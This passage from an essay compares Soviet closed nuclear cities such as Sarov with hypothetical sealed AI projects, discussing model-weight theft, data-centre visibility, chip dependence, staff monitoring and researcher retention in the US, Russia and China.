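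Whether a government could keep such a project secret is disputed. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage a country's AI projects if necessary to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. This assumes that rivals could find the projects and learn roughly how far along they were. A 2024 RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists 38 ways to steal a model and concludes that stopping the most capable states would take years of work and help from government security agencies, so even a well-funded company could not quickly match the security of a closed city like Arzamas-16 on its own.

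### Russia's technology towns and Sarov

Russia has tried a looser arrangement. In 2018 Vladimir Putin ordered the creation of ERA, a military "technopolis" in the Black Sea resort of Anapa whose research fields included AI. Many of its researchers were science graduates who did their compulsory military service in its laboratories instead of in ordinary units. This gives the army educated staff without a closed city, but conscripts leave after a year, which is a short time to learn a difficult research subject.

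Since 2021 Russia has been developing a National Centre for Physics and Mathematics and a branch of Moscow State University in Sarov, the former Arzamas-16. The centre's research programme includes AI and large data sets. The campus is outside the closed city's fence, which makes it much easier to bring in students and visiting scientists. Its planners evidently did not think this kind of work needed the closed city's full restrictions.

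In 2018 the authorities detained several engineers at the nuclear weapons institute in Sarov, a closed city, for trying to mine cryptocurrency on the institute's supercomputer. The computer was supposed to stay offline, and the security department reportedly noticed when the engineers connected it to the internet. The city's fence, the clearances and the FSB had not deterred them from trying, but the network monitoring seems to have worked better than the gate checks at Adolf Tolkachev's institute, which failed to stop him from taking secret documents home.

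### Why sequestration could work better now

A sealed AI project could be much smaller than the Soviet nuclear complex. The people who understand how to train a leading model may number in the hundreds. Those who build the data centre, maintain its cooling or drive its lorries don't need to know anything about the model. The builders could safely go home afterwards, unlike the prisoners who built Sarov, because the only secret they would know is the data centre's location.

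AI systems could further reduce the number of people a sealed project needs. They already write much of the code at leading laboratories and can run experiments for days. A project that relied on them would need fewer flats, schools and exit permits. They would also create a security problem, because an AI agent is most useful when it can read all of the project's code and results. An intruder who gained control of an agent with such broad access could learn far more than one engineer could remember. Compartmentation would reduce that risk, but it would limit the agent's work as it limited the work of Soviet engineers.

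Computers also make it easier to watch staff. Software can compare every file a researcher opens with their current task and raise an alarm the same day. This would probably have caught Tolkachev, whose borrowing record apparently nobody questioned. It would be less useful against a senior researcher with good reason to open almost every file.

AI secrets seem to lose value much faster than warhead designs, since a leading AI model may be outdated within a year. A government could therefore let people travel again fairly soon after they left secret work, and would have less excuse for making them wait as long as the refuseniks did. China has not announced any limit on such waits for its AI researchers.

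### Why it could work worse

An AI laboratory's most valuable product, the weights of its models, is also the easiest to copy. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second could send it abroad in just over two hours. Reactors produced plutonium slowly, and stealing some would have reduced the stock, whereas copying weights leaves the original file intact.

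A laboratory can slow the copying by limiting all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit a second. The same file would then take about three months to send, which gives the defenders time to notice. But this limit does not stop someone with physical access to the storage, and it does not protect an idea that a researcher can explain in five minutes. Some of the most important advances in AI are short enough to remember. A thief would need many advanced chips to use a leading model widely, so a stolen copy is more dangerous in the hands of a rival state than in those of a small group.

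Data centres would reveal a project's location much as the uranium plants did, because the largest need about as much power as the enrichment plant at Novouralsk did in 1959. Satellites can photograph their substations and cooling equipment. But companies run big data centres for many purposes, and one used to train a secret military model may look exactly the same from outside as one used to answer customers' questions. American intelligence missed the centrifuges at Novouralsk for a similar reason. A government could also divide the work among several sites, though the work would then go more slowly.

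Chips are a greater weakness for China than for the United States. The Soviet Union mined its own uranium and eventually made nearly everything else its bomb programme needed. Chinese AI companies still want foreign chips and factories, and the commerce ministry's proposal offers fast approval to companies that have chips made abroad or run computing centres there. Both arrangements require engineers to travel, and both let suppliers learn something about the customer. An American project would have trouble too, because most of the best chips come from Taiwan.

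Researchers in a sealed laboratory could still read outside research, as those at KB-11 did through its foreign subscriptions, but they would find it harder to share their own work. Chinese companies have gained users and a good reputation by releasing their models, and many researchers want to publish under their own names. A secret project would lose these advantages at once, and would benefit only if it got ahead of the open laboratories and stayed there.

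Staffing is probably the biggest difference between the Soviet program and a sealed AI project. Soviet physicists could not work for a foreign company, and a family in Ozersk compared its shops with those in Chelyabinsk, while AI researchers compare their pay with salaries in California. Metz and Tan report that when Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 new researchers, all immigrants and seven of them born in China. An American project that accepted only citizens with security clearances could lose many of its strongest candidates, and some might go to work for China. The Soviet leadership overlooked Yuli Khariton's foreign connections because it needed him, and an American project would have to make similar exceptions for a large part of its staff.

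China can keep its researchers more easily because most are citizens who already live there. But a travel ban only keeps them in the country, and can't make a founder start another company or a bored engineer work late. If a sealed project stopped producing good work, nobody outside it could tell.
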